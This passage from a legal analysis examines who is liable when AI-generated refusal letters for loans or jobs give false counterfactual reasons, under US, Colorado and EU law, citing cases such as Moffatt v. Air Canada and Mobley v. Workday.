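Anyone who sues in federal court must also show concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports the bureau had sent to businesses could sue over the false flags. It also rejected everyone's claims about badly formatted letters except Ramirez's, because there was no evidence that anyone else had opened them.

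Our applicant lost two months and a cheaper loan, which should be enough concrete harm to sue in federal court. Someone who received the same false letter and threw it away would probably fail there. That person could still try a state court, since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows state suits and the federal rule on concrete harm doesn't bind state courts.

### False letters as deception

State consumer protection laws generally forbid deceptive business practices. They suit a false counterfactual well because they cover misleading statements of any kind, whether or not the lender had to make them.

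Massachusetts has already used its law against inaccurate credit notices. In July 2025 the state's attorney general settled with Earnest Operations, a student loan company, for $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Most of the case was about discrimination, including Earnest's use of the average default rate at an applicant's college, so the amount doesn't show what the notices alone would have cost.

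In the settlement agreement, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that Earnest employees who refused an applicant chose one to three reasons for the notice from a drop-down menu. It alleges that the menu at various times left out factors that the models used, such as the applicant's type of degree and the rank of her school, and that employees picked another reason when the real one was missing. The office also alleges that Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically, and that when this model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to infer the credit model's reason without being able to see it.

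Earnest's model at least sometimes failed visibly, but a language model will nearly always produce a specific reason, so nothing would alert employees when that reason is false.

The attorney general alleged that these notices broke federal credit law and were unfair and deceptive under state law, because they kept applicants from understanding their creditworthiness. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The settlement binds only its parties and leaves applicants free to bring their own claims.

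Its terms are still the clearest statement of what an enforcer wants from a lender. Earnest must have methods to ensure that it underwrites with interpretable models, and methods that "enable validation of the accuracy of each reason" on every notice. In effect, Massachusetts imposed a stricter version of the CFPB's withdrawn footnote on one lender. Earnest must also document its algorithmic decisions and keep the records for four years, nearly twice as long as Regulation B requires.

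In Massachusetts our applicant could also sue under the same law. She would have to show that the letter was deceptive and caused her a real loss. She would recover the larger of that loss or $25, and the court would double or triple it if the lender deceived her knowingly. She could therefore recover up to $1,860 for her $620 loss, plus attorney's fees. Remedies vary in other states, and some states exempt certain lenders.

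### If she acted on the letter

The applicant's most natural complaint is that the lender told her something false and she lost money by believing it. If the lender was careless but not dishonest, such a claim is usually called negligent misrepresentation.

A small Canadian case shows how liability could work. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Another page on the site ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within days, and was still arguing with the airline the following February.

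In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, which included the chatbot. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

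The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and binds no American court. Still, a court seems unlikely to accept that a lender isn't responsible for a letter on its own letterhead because a model wrote it. Our applicant's reliance was also more reasonable than Moffatt's in one respect, because she had no way to check how the lender's model would treat a clean record, while Moffatt could have found the airline's true policy by following a link.

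The tribunal required Moffatt to prove five things, and American law is broadly similar. Our applicant can probably prove that the statement was false, that the lender was careless, and that she lost $620 as a result. The other two, a duty of care and reasonable reliance, are harder to prove.

American courts often hold that a lender owes a loan applicant no general duty of care, and many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. In response, an applicant could cite the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, under which someone who has a public duty to provide information is liable to the people whom that duty protects. The lender had a duty to give her reasons, and that duty protects applicants like her. The lender would reply that it had no duty to tell her what would have led to approval. No court seems to have decided between these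 arguments.

The lender would dispute reliance by arguing that its letter described a past decision and promised nothing about the next one. A warning in the letter that the lender's criteria might change would strengthen that argument. But in her case nothing had changed, and the statement was false when the lender sent it, so such a warning would be irrelevant.

If the statement had been true and the lender had then raised its pass mark, the applicant would have no claim for misrepresentation. She would need a promise, and "we would have approved you" isn't one. A lender that wrote "Come back with a clean record and we will approve you" would face a much stronger claim.

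Even if she wins, she can't expect the loan itself. A court usually tries to put the claimant where she would have been without the false statement, which here means with the 11% loan she turned down. The tribunal in Moffatt's case stated the same principle but awarded the difference between the two fares, so Moffatt in effect got the fare the chatbot had described.

A rejected job candidate may have no claim except misrepresentation. Suppose an employer volunteers, "With a forklift licence, we would have interviewed you." The candidate pays $200 for a course and applies again, but the model still rejects her. The employer didn't owe her reasons, so she can't complain of a defective notice. She could claim the $200, though few lawyers would take the case unless many candidates had received similar letters. The safest course for an employer is to say nothing, which is unfortunate if its counterfactuals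 are mostly true and useful.

### The company that supplied the model

Credit law applies to the model's supplier only if the supplier counts as a creditor, even though its model produced the false counterfactual and it may be richer than the lender. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau defines a creditor as anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business. The official comments also count an investor as a creditor if it influences a decision by indicating whether it will buy the loan.

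A vendor that runs applications through its own model and returns refusals that lenders nearly always follow might fit that definition. A company that only rents out a general-purpose model probably doesn't. A creditor isn't liable for another creditor's violation unless it knew or had reasonable notice of the practice before becoming involved. A vendor that sells an explanation feature it knows is untested would find it harder to claim that protection.

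#### The agency theory in *Mobley v. Workday*

The main test of supplier liability is a hiring discrimination case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday but none of the employers, as Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*. Federal discrimination law defines an employer to include its agents, and Mobley argued that Workday was their agent because employers had delegated part of their hiring to it.

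In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed on the agency theory. She reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. In May 2025 she preliminarily approved a nationwide collective action on age discrimination. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period.

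No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated or whether it acted as the employers' agent. On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the newer claims, including one that the software penalises signs of disability such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday replied that the claims are false and that its tools don't make hiring decisions. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported in July that Workday could not bring an early appeal over whether the law allows the age claims. Workday argues that two federal appeals courts have ruled out disparate-impact age claims by job applicants, according to HR Dive.

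Chang argues that the law requires only a *right* to control an agent, which employers keep even though they can't see inside a vendor's model, because they can override results, switch off features or end the contract. On this view, a vendor is an agent if it effectively decides who advances, including when recruiters almost never depart from its recommendations. A vendor that only supplies a searchable database is not an agent, and neither is a developer that publishes a model for employers to run themselves.

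Chang finds support in a California regulation of October 2025, which treats anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, including through automated systems, as an agent. He describes the regulation, Lin's orders and the plaintiffs' complaint as three independent sources that agree. The complaint is weak evidence because the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote it to argue their side.

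The theory would do little for a candidate who received a false counterfactual. Federal law doesn't require employers to explain rejections, so an agent has no duty to explain them either. The theory would matter if the explanation hid discrimination, because the candidate could then sue the vendor for the discrimination itself.

Chang contrasts Mobley's case with *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over false output from ChatGPT. The journalist who received that output had chosen the prompt and soon recognised the answer as false, so in Chang's view the journalist was still the decision-maker. A lender that writes its own instructions for a rented model is in a similar position, except that it passed the false answer on to the applicant.

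#### Colorado's division of fault

Colorado's new Act divides fault between developers and deployers, but only in suits under the state's discrimination laws. Under the text the Colorado General Assembly passed, a developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to, and the system materially influenced the decision. A chatbot company whose contract forbids credit decisions would therefore usually not be liable.

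A false counterfactual is not in itself discrimination, so this division wouldn't apply to our applicant's letter. If the letter breaks the Act's rules on notices, only the attorney general can enforce them, and the state's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. But the Act leaves existing remedies in place, and using an automated system is no defence. The applicant could therefore still sue for deception if the false statement would have been deceptive without the Act.

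#### Who pays in the end

Whoever loses in court may be able to recover the money under a contract. Chang notes that Workday already negotiates indemnity clauses (promises to cover the other side's legal losses) with more than ten thousand customers. He sees this as the answer to the objection that liability would cripple the software industry. An indemnity doesn't reduce what the applicant can claim, but it can leave a company that chose not to check its letters with little reason to start checking them.

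Small lenders may get no indemnity. The standard terms for general-purpose language models commonly disclaim accuracy and limit the supplier's liability to roughly what the customer has paid. Under such a limit, a lender that paid $1,000 for its model last year could recover at most about $1,000 of a $10,000 punitive award.

Colorado voids contract clauses that protect a developer or deployer from damages for its own part in discrimination. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, advises businesses to check their contracts for such clauses before January. The ban doesn't cover losses from a refusal letter that was false but not discriminatory, and companies may still insure themselves against either kind of loss.

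### Europe

If our lender operated in the European Union, her strongest claim would be under Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles a person to compensation for damage from a breach. A false counterfactual would probably count as a breach, because the lender has to explain the principles it actually applied. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that the person must prove damage as well as a breach, although the damage needn't be serious. Her extra interest should qualify if she can show that the false letter caused it.

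The lender escapes liability only if it proves that it was "not in any way" responsible for the event that caused the damage. Blaming the model is unlikely to succeed, since the lender chose the model and sent the letter. A supplier that processes data only on the lender's instructions is liable if it ignored those instructions or broke one of the GDPR's duties for processors. An agency such as SCHUFA, which produces scores on its own account, has its own duty to explain and can be liable if its explanation is false.

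There is no equivalent of the American cap on class actions, and consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many people. Regulators can also fine a firm up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating people's rights to information. A first offence involving a few letters would lead to a much smaller fine, or just a reprimand.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive wouldn't help our applicant, even if she proved that the model was defective, because her $620 loss is purely financial. The directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. But it compensates only for death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Its preamble excludes purely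 financial loss and discrimination as grounds for a claim.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, might have helped claimants. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a firm's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 for lack of agreement, and the AI Act has no compensation rules of its own.

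Liability therefore depends on national law. In Germany, for example, people who negotiate a contract owe each other a duty of care even if they never sign, and a careless false statement can breach it. A refused applicant could sue on this basis, but she would have to prove the statement was false without the disclosure rules that the withdrawn directive would have given her.

### Claims and defences

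| Defendant | Claim | What the applicant must prove | Main defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lender (US) | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Inaccurate or incomplete reasons, plus a loss for actual damages or, typically, recklessness for punitive damages | Inadvertent error despite reasonable procedures |
| Lender (US) | State consumer protection law | A deceptive statement that caused a loss | The statement didn't cause the loss |
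| Lender or employer (US) | Negligent misrepresentation | A duty of care, a careless false statement, reasonable reliance and a loss | No duty of care, and no promise about the next application |
| Employer (US) | FCRA | The employer did not send her the report before rejecting her | It sent the report, or its reading of the law was reasonable |
| Model supplier (US) | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The supplier regularly takes part in credit decisions and was responsible for the bad notice | It only supplied a tool, or had no notice of the lender's practice |
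| Model supplier (US) | Discrimination law, as the employer's agent | The employer delegated hiring decisions to the supplier, and they were discriminatory | The employer made the decisions |
| Developer or deployer (Colorado) | State discrimination law | Discrimination, with each company's share of the fault | For a developer, that the deployer used the system in an unintended way |
| Lender or scoring agency (EU) | GDPR compensation | A breach, damage and a causal link | It was in no way responsible |
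| Model supplier (EU) | Product Liability Directive | A defect that caused injury, property damage or loss of data | The loss was purely financial |
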